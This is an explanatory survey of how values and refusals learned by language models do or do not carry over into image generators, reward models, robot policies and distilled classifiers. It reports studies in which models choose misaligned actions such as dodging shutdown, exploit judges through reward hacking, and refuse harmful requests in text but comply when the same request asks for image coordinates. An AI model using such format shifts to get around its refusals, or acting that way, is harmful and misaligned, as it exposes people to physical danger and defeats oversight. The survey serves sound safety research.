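# Whether values and judgments learned by language models transfer into non-language models

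## What can be transferred, and by which routes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse requests that would get someone hurt. The trained model has fairly steady tendencies to favor some things over others, and it will also label an act as harmful or harmless when asked. Engineers who build other kinds of AI now use language models to label data for image generators, to score pictures and sounds, and as parts of robot controllers. Something the language model learned often transfers to these other systems, but it isn't always the values the engineers wanted.

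Here, a *value* is a model's stable tendency to rank some outcomes or actions above others across many situations. This differs from the "value function" in reinforcement learning, which predicts future reward. A *judgment* is a single verdict on a particular case, such as "this request is harmful" or "this image is better". The *teacher* is the model whose outputs or weights supply the training signal, and the *student* is the model trained with them. A *modality* is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, sound or motor commands.

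### How a language model comes by its values

Values begin to form in pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict ordinary text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. They then gave each model written scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as dodging a shutdown. The model trained on unfiltered web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding about 1% of synthetic documents about well-behaved AIs cut that to 9%, and on questions for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Later safety training reduced the difference between the two models but did not eliminate it.

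Human feedback is another route. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for the model to imitate (supervised fine-tuning) and then ranked the model's own outputs. The researchers trained a second network to predict the rankings, then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to push the language model towards answers that this network scored highly. They acknowledged that the result follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. The method was first developed outside language, for simulated robots and Atari games.

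Fine-tuning on examples seems to change a language model's values more than preference training does. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's value on a topic as the average probability that its answers support, oppose or stay neutral on it. Fine-tuning on examples changed these probabilities early and by a lot. Standard preference training afterwards hardly changed them, because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual datasets express nearly the same values. The paper also includes a small transfer between language models. A Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, became much more neutral on immigration (the neutral share rose by 0.38, most of it in the first tenth of training), probably because GPT-3.5 tended to answer that way.

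*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced human labels for harm with written principles and a language model's judgments. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, which complied with harmful requests. They asked it to criticise each harmful answer in the light of one of 16 principles, drawn at random, and to rewrite the answer. They then fine-tuned a model on the rewrites. The next stage used *AI feedback*, meaning preference labels or scores from a model instead of from people. A language model read two answers to the same prompt, along with a principle, and chose the less harmful one. The researchers used its probabilities as the labels, so a 70–30 preference was not rounded to 1–0. They mixed 182,831 of these comparisons with human comparisons about helpfulness and trained with reinforcement learning as before.

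Anthropic, the company behind that work, published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, Anthropic explains why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways, whereas the older constitution listed standalone principles. To help train future versions, Claude uses the document to write training data and rank possible responses. The constitution covers the general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

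### The systems on the receiving end

A *vision-language model* (VLM) is a language model that also takes images and usually answers in text. A visual encoder turns each image into vectors, and the language model processes these together with the word vectors as one sequence. So a VLM given a photograph of a ladder on a wet floor can write that someone may fall.

A *diffusion image generator* starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until a picture is left. The prompt steers each step through a *text encoder*, which turns words into guiding vectors. In some current generators, the text encoder is a complete VLM. Qwen-Image 2.1, for instance, uses Qwen3-VL, but takes only its internal vectors for the words of the prompt, not any reply it would have written.

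A *reward model* gives each output a number, which training then raises. Developers usually fit it to pairs. If $y_w$ is the preferred output for a prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one, the model's scores $r$ should make the observed choice likely:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison, and an output that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. The output $y$ doesn't have to be text.

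A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is a robot policy with a vision-language model at its core. In the common design, described in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a visual encoder processes camera images, a language backbone combines the result with an instruction such as "pick up the red block", and an action decoder turns the backbone's vectors into movements. Most VLAs learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, many from people steering a robot by remote control.

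A *non-language model* is one whose output is not text, even if it contains a language model. Image generators and robot policies count, but a vision-language model that answers in sentences does not. A reward model outputs only a number, but it is used to train other models, and the question is what those models learn from it.

### Knowing, judging, acting, ranking

"The model has good values" can mean at least four things, which people easily confuse. A model may know what people value, meaning it can predict what they would approve of. It may give the right verdict when someone asks. It may act on that verdict when doing a task. And its choices over many outcomes may form one consistent ranking.

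The helpful-only model of Bai and colleagues shows how loosely the first three (knowledge, verdicts and behaviour) can be connected. It recommended an app when asked for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, then pointed to the invasion of privacy when asked to criticise that answer. The model had the relevant knowledge throughout, but it did not act on it in its first answer and gave a verdict only when asked for a critique.

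*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) measured this gap in five open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters. Each scenario came in two versions, one asking the model to identify a harm and one asking it to help cause that harm. The share of cases in which a model clearly recognised the harm but still gave substantive help ranged from 4% for human trafficking to 79% for surveillance system design. Closed commercial models did far better. Their average compliance with the harmful version was between 0.2% and 12.6%, though Bugaud accessed them through a product that adds its own filters.

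A milder form of the gap appears in everyday advice. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) asked four models which of ten basic human values their advice should encourage, then had them write the advice. Agreement between the two was 0.40 to 0.50 on a scale where random labels score about 0.30, and reasoning before answering lowered it in three of the four models. Some of the shortfall is presumably noise, since the model that detected values in the advice matched human annotators only moderately well. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that self-reported and enacted values correlated at 0.3 for models and only slightly higher, at 0.4, for human participants.

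Consistent ranking is a separate property again. It requires completeness (for any two outcomes the model prefers one or is indifferent) and transitivity (if it prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, it prefers $x$ to $z$). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this with forced choices among 500 written outcomes and fitted each outcome a utility with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The chance that the model picks outcome $a$ over outcome $b$ then depends on how far apart the two means lie, measured against the spread:

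$$z = \frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}, \qquad \Pr(a \text{ over } b) = \Phi(z)$$

The cumulative normal distribution $\Phi$ converts the gap $z$ into a probability, which is one half when the gap is zero. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were cyclic, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested amounts instead, such as what a given person would pay for an item or for a swap, and found that no single utility function could reproduce the answers. The two results are compatible because the first concerns the order of preferences and the second concerns their size, a difference that matters for anyone who wants to use a language model's numbers as a training signal.

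A model can also rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted rankings for seven models that predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and similar pieces after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the piece won. Pieces written for a highly ranked outcome beat pieces written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. When the models were simply urged to work hard, their pieces won 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect the improvement. Choices with consequences are a better guide to behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty describe later actions substantially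 better than stated preferences do.

### When a change counts as transfer

*Transfer* means a change in the student's behaviour towards the teacher's verdicts, caused by the teacher's signal and present on cases outside the training data. Let $A$ be the share of new cases on which a student's behaviour matches the teacher's verdict. Then

$$T = A(\text{student trained with the teacher's signal}) - A(\text{same student trained without it})$$

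and a claim of transfer needs $T$ to be reliably above zero. The subtraction is there because a student may agree with the teacher for reasons of its own, for instance because both learned from the same web data.

Transfer has to be tested on new cases because the same labels can fit different values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of a language model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One copy's documents attributed them to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical training data on cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy went on to choose cheaper items in art and transport, while the second leaned pro-American on political questions. A test on cheese could not have told them apart. Labels about pictures or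 movements will leave the underlying value at least as unclear.

A model can also look safe by being unhelpful. An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but, as Bai and colleagues remark, completely useless. This is usually easy to spot in text, although some cases are doubtful, such as the 22 prompts that repeatedly returned an empty string and that Bugaud counted as silent refusals. It is harder to spot in a robot, because an arm may stay still due to a refusal, a misunderstanding or a jam. The remedy is a *matched pair*, two test cases that differ only in the factor under study. For example, a tester can ask the robot to pour water into a glass, then to pour it over a plugged-in power strip. A student that fails at both is only clumsy, but one that fills the glass and leaves the power strip alone has given some evidence of a value.

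### The routes, and where a value can drop out

Take one value, "do not put people in danger", and suppose that the teacher holds it firmly in conversation.

Training on the teacher's *labels* is the simplest route. The teacher marks examples, and the student learns to reproduce the marks or to favour the outputs the teacher preferred. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou et al., 2024) collected comparisons of text, image, video and audio outputs from people and models such as GPT-4o. Training directly on preference pairs raised the image output of Chameleon-7B, a model that produces both text and pictures, from −0.80 to −0.65 on ImageReward, an automatic preference score. This gain shows that preferences can be transferred through labels, but it is little evidence about moral values, because the preferences concern how well an output follows instructions and people supplied many of them. The weakness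 of labels for transferring moral values is that they contain so little information. "Picture B is better" does not record that picture A showed a child near a saw, and if B was also brighter, the student may learn to prefer brightness instead. Labels are also noisier outside text, with agreement among human annotators falling from 73.2% on text answers to 58.7% on generated audio.

With *scores*, the student produces an output, a judge or reward model rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. Ji and colleagues also tried this on Chameleon-7B and reached −0.52. The value can be lost when a single score combines danger, beauty and fidelity to the prompt, because a picture's beauty may offset its danger. It can also be lost later through *reward hacking*, in which the student raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing what the score was meant to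 measure. Bai and colleagues saw a mild form of this in text, where their over-trained models began telling people who had sent hostile prompts that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

A developer can also skip the signal and *build the language model into* the new system, as in a VLA. The backbone arrives with everything it knows about knives and toddlers. But the usual training on demonstrations minimises

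$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the demonstrator's movement at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ the camera images and joint readings so far, and $l$ the instruction. The loss falls only when the policy $\pi_\theta$ makes the demonstrated movements more probable. If no demonstrator ever refused an instruction, nothing in it teaches the arm to refuse, and the backbone's refusals were sentences to begin with. There is a precedent within language models. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat had been enough for chat, but did not carry over to settings where the model acts through software tools. Examples of good conduct cut misaligned actions there only from 22% to 15%; the same examples with the ethical reasoning written out cut them to 3%. A recorded arm movement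 comes with no reasoning at all.

Some traits can transfer through *unrelated data*. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-VL that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They trained a second copy, the student, on only 100,000 of these sequences, then installed it as the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image. Given the prompt "My favorite cute creature", the generator drew a cat 8.9 percentage points more often than before. But students of a teacher told to hate cats also led to more cats, even on prompts about a loved animal, so the topic transferred mostly without the attitude towards it. The effect may also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that in text models it weakens or vanishes when the system prompt differs between training and testing. Nobody in these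 experiments tried to transfer a rule about danger, such as "do not endanger people". If such a rule behaved as the cat preference did, the student would pick up the subject of people in danger but not the prohibition.

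## How one model's judgments change when the input or output is not text

A vision-language model can receive the same case as text or as an image, and some of these models can answer with either a sentence or a position in the image. If the model's judgments depend on the format, even though its weights stay the same, an engineer who collects those judgments to train another model will get different training data depending on the format used.

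### The same dilemma in words and in pictures

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, built a generator of moral dilemmas called the Moral Dilemma Simulation. The dilemmas involve situations such as a runaway trolley, a shark attack or a vaccine policy, and each ends in a yes-or-no question about whether to act. The generator draws each dilemma as a scene from a simple video game, with the written description printed inside the image. The team gave the same dilemmas to six models in three ways. In text mode, the model got a short written description. In image mode, it got only the image. In caption mode, it first described the image and copied out the printed text, then answered from that caption alone.

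The caption mode is there because a picture contains many details that a terse description leaves out. If a model answers differently when shown the picture, the cause could be those details and not the act of seeing. A caption has the details but no pixels, so it splits the difference in two. For any measure of behaviour $m$,

$$m_{\text{image}} - m_{\text{text}} = \underbrace{(m_{\text{caption}} - m_{\text{text}})}_{\text{extra context}} + \underbrace{(m_{\text{image}} - m_{\text{caption}})}_{\text{seeing}}$$

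The simplest experiment varied only the number of lives at stake, from saving one person at the cost of ten to saving ten at the cost of one. In text, Llama-3.2-90B's probability of acting rose from about 0.1 at the worst ratio to 0.6 at the best. With images, it stayed between 0.30 and 0.35 whatever the ratio. Yang and colleagues summarise such curves by the slope of a straight line, which is the change in the probability of acting for each additional net life saved. A line through Llama's two end points rises by about 0.028 per life in text and by at most 0.003 with images. Captions gave much the same curves as text in most models, so the insensitivity was tied to image input. Misreading is an unlikely cause, since Llama could copy the text printed in these images with 99% accuracy.

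LLaVA-v1.6-34B, an older open model, changed even more. Its probability of acting was near 0.1 in text and near 1.0 with images, again regardless of the ratio. Yang and colleagues conclude that the image bypassed the model's safety training entirely, which seems too strong because LLaVA had received little safety training. Its slope was also close to zero in all three modes, so the number of lives barely affected its answers even in text, and the image only changed its default answer from no to yes.

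Image input doesn't have this effect on every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash was about as sensitive to the number of lives with images as with text, and Qwen3-VL-32B was more consistent than the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. In the larger set of dilemmas, Gemini's refusal rates were only about 1% in text and 0.5% with images, according to the paper's appendix, although the paper describes Gemini as refusing often in text and hardly ever with images.

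Images also weakened some moral rules. The team estimated how much each feature of a dilemma raises or lowers the log odds of acting, where the odds are the probability of acting divided by the probability of not acting. One feature was whether the model must harm a person as a means of saving others. In text, this shifted Llama's log odds by −0.42, which cuts the odds by about a third. The shift was −0.24 with captions and +0.06 with images. Of the total change of 0.48, 0.18 came from the extra context and 0.30 from the visual input. Another feature, whether the decision-maker gains from acting, made LLaVA less willing to act in text (−0.17) but more willing with images (+0.46).

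In text, the models clearly preferred to save humans over animals, the young over the old and civilians over criminals, but also women over men and the poor over the rich. With images, nearly all of these preferences shrank towards zero, and whether that is a loss depends on the preference. A separate analysis seems to show the opposite. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the share of decisions explained by who the characters were rose from 58% with captions to 95% with images, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence that images amplify bias. But these are shares of a fixed total, and the share explained by the number of lives fell from about 22% to under 5%. When the number of lives has less influence on a model's decisions, other factors make up a larger share even if their effects are no stronger than before.

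### When pictures help, and when models ignore them

Strong models can do better on moral questions with images than with text. In *MM-MoralBench*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) turned 1,160 everyday moral violations into generated images, each with a speech bubble for the main character. Models had to say whether the behaviour was wrong, name the moral principle it violated, and choose what the character should say. They then replaced each image with a text description and repeated the test. GPT-5 scored 0.771 with images and 0.728 with text, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.710 and 0.678. A weaker model, mPLUG-Owl2, fell from 0.681 with text to 0.476 with images, not far above the 0.381 expected from guessing.

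To identify the cause of each error, Yan and colleagues classified it as visual if the model got the text version right, and moral if it failed both versions. Larger models in the same family made fewer visual errors but about as many moral ones. Better visual perception helps a model apply the moral knowledge it already has without adding to that knowledge.

The two benchmarks' results conflict less than they seem to. Yang tested mostly small or old models, and the one that resisted the effect best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, belongs to a family that also did well with Yan's pictures. The tasks also differ. In *MM-MoralBench*, the picture helps to identify a violation that most people would recognise, and the speech bubble often states it. Yang's dilemmas have no agreed answer, and they test whether the model keeps weighing the same considerations. A model could be good at recognising a theft in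 a drawing and still stop taking into account how many people a trolley would hit.

If a model judges images badly because it misperceives them, one remedy is to have it judge a text description instead. *Is a Good Description Worth a Thousand Pictures?*, a 2024 workshop paper, tested this with GPT-4 and an early LLaVA. Moral judgments based only on descriptions were virtually as good as those based on images for GPT-4, and slightly worse for LLaVA. Yang's results with captions agree with this on the number of lives, though the captions had already weakened some of the models' other preferences. The remedy also depends on what the caption includes. If a description of a kitchen omits the toddler by the stove, the model can't take the toddler into account.

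A model may also be given a picture and not use it. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 8,444 images with several written actions, which people rated for acceptability from 1 to 5. The raters also marked whether they based each rating on the text, the image or both. One action, accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger, sounds risky in writing, but the image shows an overheated person, a concerned older adult and a public place in daylight, and the raters judged it neutral.

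Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, rated the same actions, and all six scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on a standard ranking measure. Park and colleagues then tested whether the models ordered pairs of actions as human raters did, using pairs that shared an image and whose average human ratings differed by at least one point. The models matched the human order for 53% to 62% of pairs, where chance is 50%. A single human rater agreed with the other two 71.8% of the time, so the models' margin over chance was between about a seventh and just over half of a person's.

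The models' explanations suggest that this happened because they often didn't use the image. When people had based their judgment on the image, alone or with the text, 54% to 79% of the models' explanations based the verdict on the text alone or gave no clear basis for it. Many of these explanations described the image accurately but didn't use it to reach the verdict. The exact shares are uncertain because an AI judge classified the explanations, and people agreed with its labels only 71.5% of the time. But a behavioural test supports the same conclusion. When the team replaced an image with a grey patch, the rating often stayed the same, even if the model's explanation had appeared to depend on the image. Removing the text changed the rating more often.

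Pictures strongly affected the models' judgments in one experiment and barely affected them in another, probably because the experiments presented their cases differently. Yang's image mode put the whole dilemma in the picture, so the model had no separate text to rely on. Park's actions were always described in writing, so the model could judge them without looking at the picture. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, likewise found that misleading changes to the text reversed the verdicts of 23 models more often than misleading changes to the image did. Following the caption is a serious weakness in a vision-language model meant to judge pictures.

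### The same request with coordinates for an answer

Changing the output affects refusals more than changing the input does. Many vision-language models can answer with a point or a box in the image instead of a sentence, which is called *visual grounding*. A software agent can click on that point and a robot can reach for it, so a harmful answer given as coordinates may turn into an action without anyone reading it.

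In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) made 15,401 pairs of harmful requests. Both requests in a pair had the same image and intent, but one asked for a text answer and the other for coordinates. One pair was about which object to place on a fast conveyor belt so that it would roll off and injure someone nearby. The model replied that it couldn't help when asked for text, but drew a box around a suitable object when asked for coordinates.

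Of the pairs, 659 concerned direct harm, 14,578 asked the model to pick out a person based on a stereotype, and 164 reversed the safety rules in Asimov-2.0, a benchmark for robots. The table gives the refusal rates in percent for direct harm, social bias and robot hazards, in that order.

| Model | Text refusal (direct / bias / robot) | Coordinate refusal (direct / bias / robot) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6 / 88.9 / 86.0 | 74.1 / 40.9 / 39.6 |
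| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 56.8 / 73.4 / 27.4 | 7.7 / 5.3 / 3.7 |
| Molmo2-8B | 45.3 / 42.3 / 39.6 | 1.6 / 21.8 / 12.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.0 / 88.8 / 45.7 | 9.7 / 15.0 / 4.9 |
| VisionReasoner-7B | 41.0 / 86.1 / 20.1 | 3.9 / 0.6 / 3.0 |
| Average | 62.9 / 75.9 / 43.8 | 19.4 / 16.7 / 12.7 |

In every category, every model refused less often when answering with coordinates. The scoring probably understates the gap, because it counted empty answers and boxes around irrelevant things as refusals, even if the model had only failed to find the target. A weakness of the study is that Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the five models tested, also scored all the answers and helped write many of the requests.

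The gap might exist only because a request for coordinates leaves little room to refuse. To test this, Shayegani and colleagues told the models to decline harmful requests by returning a dummy box in the corner of the image. Claude's coordinate refusals on robot hazards rose from 39.6% to 73.2%, but Qwen3-VL-8B's rose only from 4.9% to 11.0%, and Qwen got slightly worse on social bias. The same instruction also made Qwen refuse 43.7% of harmless text questions in the direct-harm category, up from none. The lack of a way to refuse therefore explains part of Claude's gap but little of Qwen's.

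VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it answers, which makes the failure easier to see. On the social-bias requests, its reasoning supported refusal 64.5% of the time, but its answer marked a person or object in over 99% of cases. The same mismatch between judgment and action appears in text-only models, but here it occurs within a single response.

In the most informative experiments, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on mixtures that each included 1,548 ordinary pointing examples but differed in the form of their safety data. One mixture had 20 refusals, all to requests for text, and another had 100, all to requests for coordinates. Each mixture also had harmless requests in the same form as its refused ones, which the model should answer.

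| Training data | Text refusal (direct / bias / robot) | Coordinate refusal (direct / bias / robot) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0 / 88.8 / 45.7 | 9.7 / 15.0 / 4.9 |
| Safety data in text form | 86.5 / 88.3 / 63.4 | 1.8 / 0.0 / 3.0 |
| Safety data in coordinate form | 95.6 / 96.3 / 84.8 | 94.2 / 91.7 / 71.3 |

Safety data in text form made the model safer in text on two of the three categories, but less safe in coordinates on all three. Safety data in coordinate form made it safer in both. The two sets differed in size (20 refusals against 100), which makes the comparison less clear, though 20 were enough to raise refusals in text. The drop in coordinate safety below the original model's level probably has another cause. All the pointing examples answer with coordinates, so they may have taught the model to always give coordinates when asked for them. None of the team's mixtures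 contained the pointing examples alone, which would have shown whether they caused the drop.

Still, the asymmetry is large, and it matters for any plan to train a model's values in conversation and then use them elsewhere. The same model produced both the sentences and the boxes, yet its refusals did not carry over from one to the other. However, a training mixture with only 120 refusals, 100 of them in coordinate form, raised coordinate refusal to 96.5% on direct harm and left the model's pointing ability unchanged. On the robot hazards, which the training data did not cover, the same mixture raised refusal from 2.8% to 97.2% when a human was at risk, but only to 59.0% when the harm was to the robot and 64.0% when it was to property.

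On a separate set of harmless questions that look suspicious, the original model refused 15.3%. The full mixture raised this to 24.7%, and the mixture with coordinate-form safety data alone raised it to 55.0%. Some of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from a general reluctance to answer.

### A possible explanation inside the network

Refusal may depend on a small part of the network that responds mainly to wording. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, looked for individual neurons that drive refusal in ten vision-language models. They first measured how often each model refused when given an image and a neutral request to list the steps of the activity it showed. When the image showed a harmful scene, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across the models. When the image contained a written harmful request, all ten models refused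 more often, at rates between 62% and 100%.

To find the neurons, the team first picked out candidates whose activity differed between harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. They then replaced one neuron's activity at a time with its average on harmless requests, as if that neuron had been given a harmless input. The effect of neuron $n$ is the resulting drop in the probability that the answer begins with a refusal:

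$$\Delta P_n = P_{\text{refuse}}(\text{normal}) - P_{\text{refuse}}(n \text{ replaced})$$

The team counted a neuron as a safety neuron if its effect stood out clearly from those of 300 comparison neurons. Other neurons can take over when one is inactive, so the team repeated the search three times, each time switching off the neurons it had already found.

The search with text requests found 48 to 130 safety neurons per model, with an average of 88, or roughly one neuron in ten thousand. Switching them off together cut refusals of similar harmful requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. The search with harmful images found zero to nine neurons per model. Switching those off had little consistent effect on new images, with no change larger than 6.3 points. When a harmful image came with a neutral question, switching off the neurons found with text requests cut refusals by about 20 points on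 average.

This would explain a good deal. If a model's safety training mostly built a mechanism that responds to harmful wording, a picture would trigger it only in part, and so might a request in the form of a pointing task. Shayegani and colleagues have some evidence for the second half of this. They took the network's internal vector $h$ at the end of each prompt and measured where it lay between the average for harmless text prompts, $\mu_0$, and the average for harmful ones, $\mu_1$:

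$$s(h) = \frac{(h-\mu_0)\cdot(\mu_1-\mu_0)}{\lVert \mu_1-\mu_0 \rVert^2}$$

A score of 0 means that the network represents a prompt like an average harmless one, and a score of 1 means that it represents the prompt like an average harmful one. Harmful requests for coordinates scored closer to 0 than the same requests for text, and they moved towards 1 after the successful fine-tuning. Harmless requests stayed near 0. This fits the idea that the network did not represent the requests for coordinates as harmful before the fine-tuning, but the correlation can't show that the position of the vector caused the network to comply.

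The evidence for this explanation is limited. Li and colleagues tested only written answers, so it is a guess that requests for coordinates fail to activate the same neurons. In some models, switching off the text neurons mainly removed stock refusal phrases and left much of the decision to refuse in place. The search also covered only the language part of each model, and one dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful images. A model can also refuse harmful images without identifiable visual safety neurons. Gemma-4-31B refused most requests with harmful images, even though the search found no such neurons in it. In the models where the team could measure it, the response to harmful images was spread over at least 50 directions in the network's internal space, compared with about five for text. These experiments concern only refusal, so they don't explain why Llama stopped counting lives when given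 a picture.

### Opinions in generated images

OpenAI's *Vi presenterer 4o-bildegenerering* (2025), the Norwegian announcement of a new image generator, describes the generator as part of GPT-4o itself. People could therefore ask the same model for its opinion in text and in an image. Those who tried this informally soon after the release found that GPT-4o expressed stronger opinions in images than in text.

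The images are not enough to establish what GPT-4o "really" thinks. OpenAI may have trained it to be bland in writing but not in drawings, but GPT-4o may instead adopt a different persona when it draws. It may also have learned from comics, which tend to be dramatic, so that its comics express strong feelings about almost anything. Asking the model to write the script of a comic and then to draw the same comic could separate some of these possibilities. If the script is just as dramatic, the genre is responsible rather than the image format.

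*Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), a more systematic study of political opinions, found political leanings in both the text and the images that ChatGPT produced, but their strength and direction varied with the theme. A handful of prompts could therefore make a model look more opinionated in text or in images, depending on which themes they cover.

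## Training a student on a teacher's labels across modalities

A website that checks millions of uploaded pictures can't afford to run a large language model on each one. Its engineers can instead have the large model label a sample of cases, then train a small image classifier on those labels. This method is called *cross-modal distillation* when the teacher (the large model) and the student (the classifier) work on different modalities. The student can learn only the parts of the teacher's judgment that it can reconstruct from pixels.

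### From paired data to a trained student

Engineers start with paired data, meaning two records of the same case, such as a photograph and the message posted with it. The teacher reads the message and gives each possible verdict a probability, such as 0.9 for "unsafe" and 0.1 for "safe". Unlike the single label "unsafe", these probabilities, or *soft labels*, also show how close the case was. The student receives only the photograph and produces its own probabilities, and training brings them closer to the teacher's. After training, the student judges new photographs without the teacher or the messages.

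Many teachers are so confident that their soft labels are almost exactly 1 and 0. A *temperature* $\tau$ flattens them. If $z_k$ is a network's raw score for verdict $k$, its probability at that temperature is

$$p^{(\tau)}_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. A temperature of 2 turns 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25.

Xie, Xu and Sanguinetti (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Criteria for Knowledge Distillation in Multimodal Learning*, write the full loss as a weighted sum. With $c$ for the teacher's input (the message), $v$ for the student's input (the image), $p$ for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's and $y$ for the correct label,

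$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,q(v)\big) + \lambda\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(\tau)}(c)\,\big\|\,q^{(\tau)}(v)\big)$$

The cross-entropy CE is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label, which usually comes from people. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/q_k)$, is zero when teacher and student assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the teacher's influence relative to the label's, and the factor $\tau^2$ compensates for the weaker training signal at high temperatures. If the language model is the only annotator, there is no separate label and $\lambda$ is 1.

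### Why the student learns an average

The same image can come with many different messages, but the student has to give one answer for all of them. Take $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=1$, and let $\bar p_k(v)=\mathbb{E}[p_k(c)\mid v]$ be the teacher's average probability for verdict $k$ over all the messages that accompany image $v$. The student's expected loss on that image is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(c)\,\|\,q(v))\mid v\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k(c)\log p_k(c)\,\Big|\,v\Big] - \sum_k \bar p_k(v)\log q_k(v)$$

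The first term on the right doesn't depend on the student. The second is the cross-entropy between $\bar p$ and $q$, which is smallest when $q=\bar p$. So the best possible student outputs the teacher's average verdict given what the student can see, and neither more data nor a larger network will improve on that. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the same result for agents that imitate a better-informed agent.

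Suppose a photograph shows an adult handing a child a cup of clear liquid. One message says that the cup holds cleaning fluid, and the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9. Another says that it holds water, and the teacher gives 0.1. If 80% of the training pairs with this picture mention cleaning fluid, the student learns

$$0.8\times 0.9 + 0.2\times 0.1 = 0.74$$

for both. At a threshold of 0.5 it flags every such picture, so it misjudges every safe case, even though the teacher got them all right. With the proportions reversed, it would learn 0.26 and let every dangerous case through. The student's verdict therefore depends on how often each message occurred in the training data, which has nothing to do with the teacher's values.

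The average loss in this example can't fall below about 0.25, however long the training runs. Raising the temperature to 2 would change the student's ordinary output from 0.74 to about 0.78, which still doesn't separate the two cases. Human labels wouldn't separate them either if the labelers had also read the messages.

Averaging can even leave a student worse off than if it had never had a teacher. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with an agent facing four doors. The first hides a reward of 1 but opens only with a code, which the agent has to find by trial and error. The other three hide one reward of 2 and two penalties of 2, in random order. The teacher knows which door hides the reward of 2 and always opens it. A student that copies the teacher without knowing this picks one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, when it could have earned 1 by learning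 the code.

The teacher in this example never needs the code, so it never shows how to act without knowing which door is good. Labels for moral verdicts probably have the same defect. If the teacher is always told what the cup contains, its labels include no examples of what to do when the contents are unknown, such as sending the picture to a person.

One remedy is to limit the teacher to information that the student also has. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a sufficient condition for exact imitation:

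$$a^T \perp o^T \mid o^S$$

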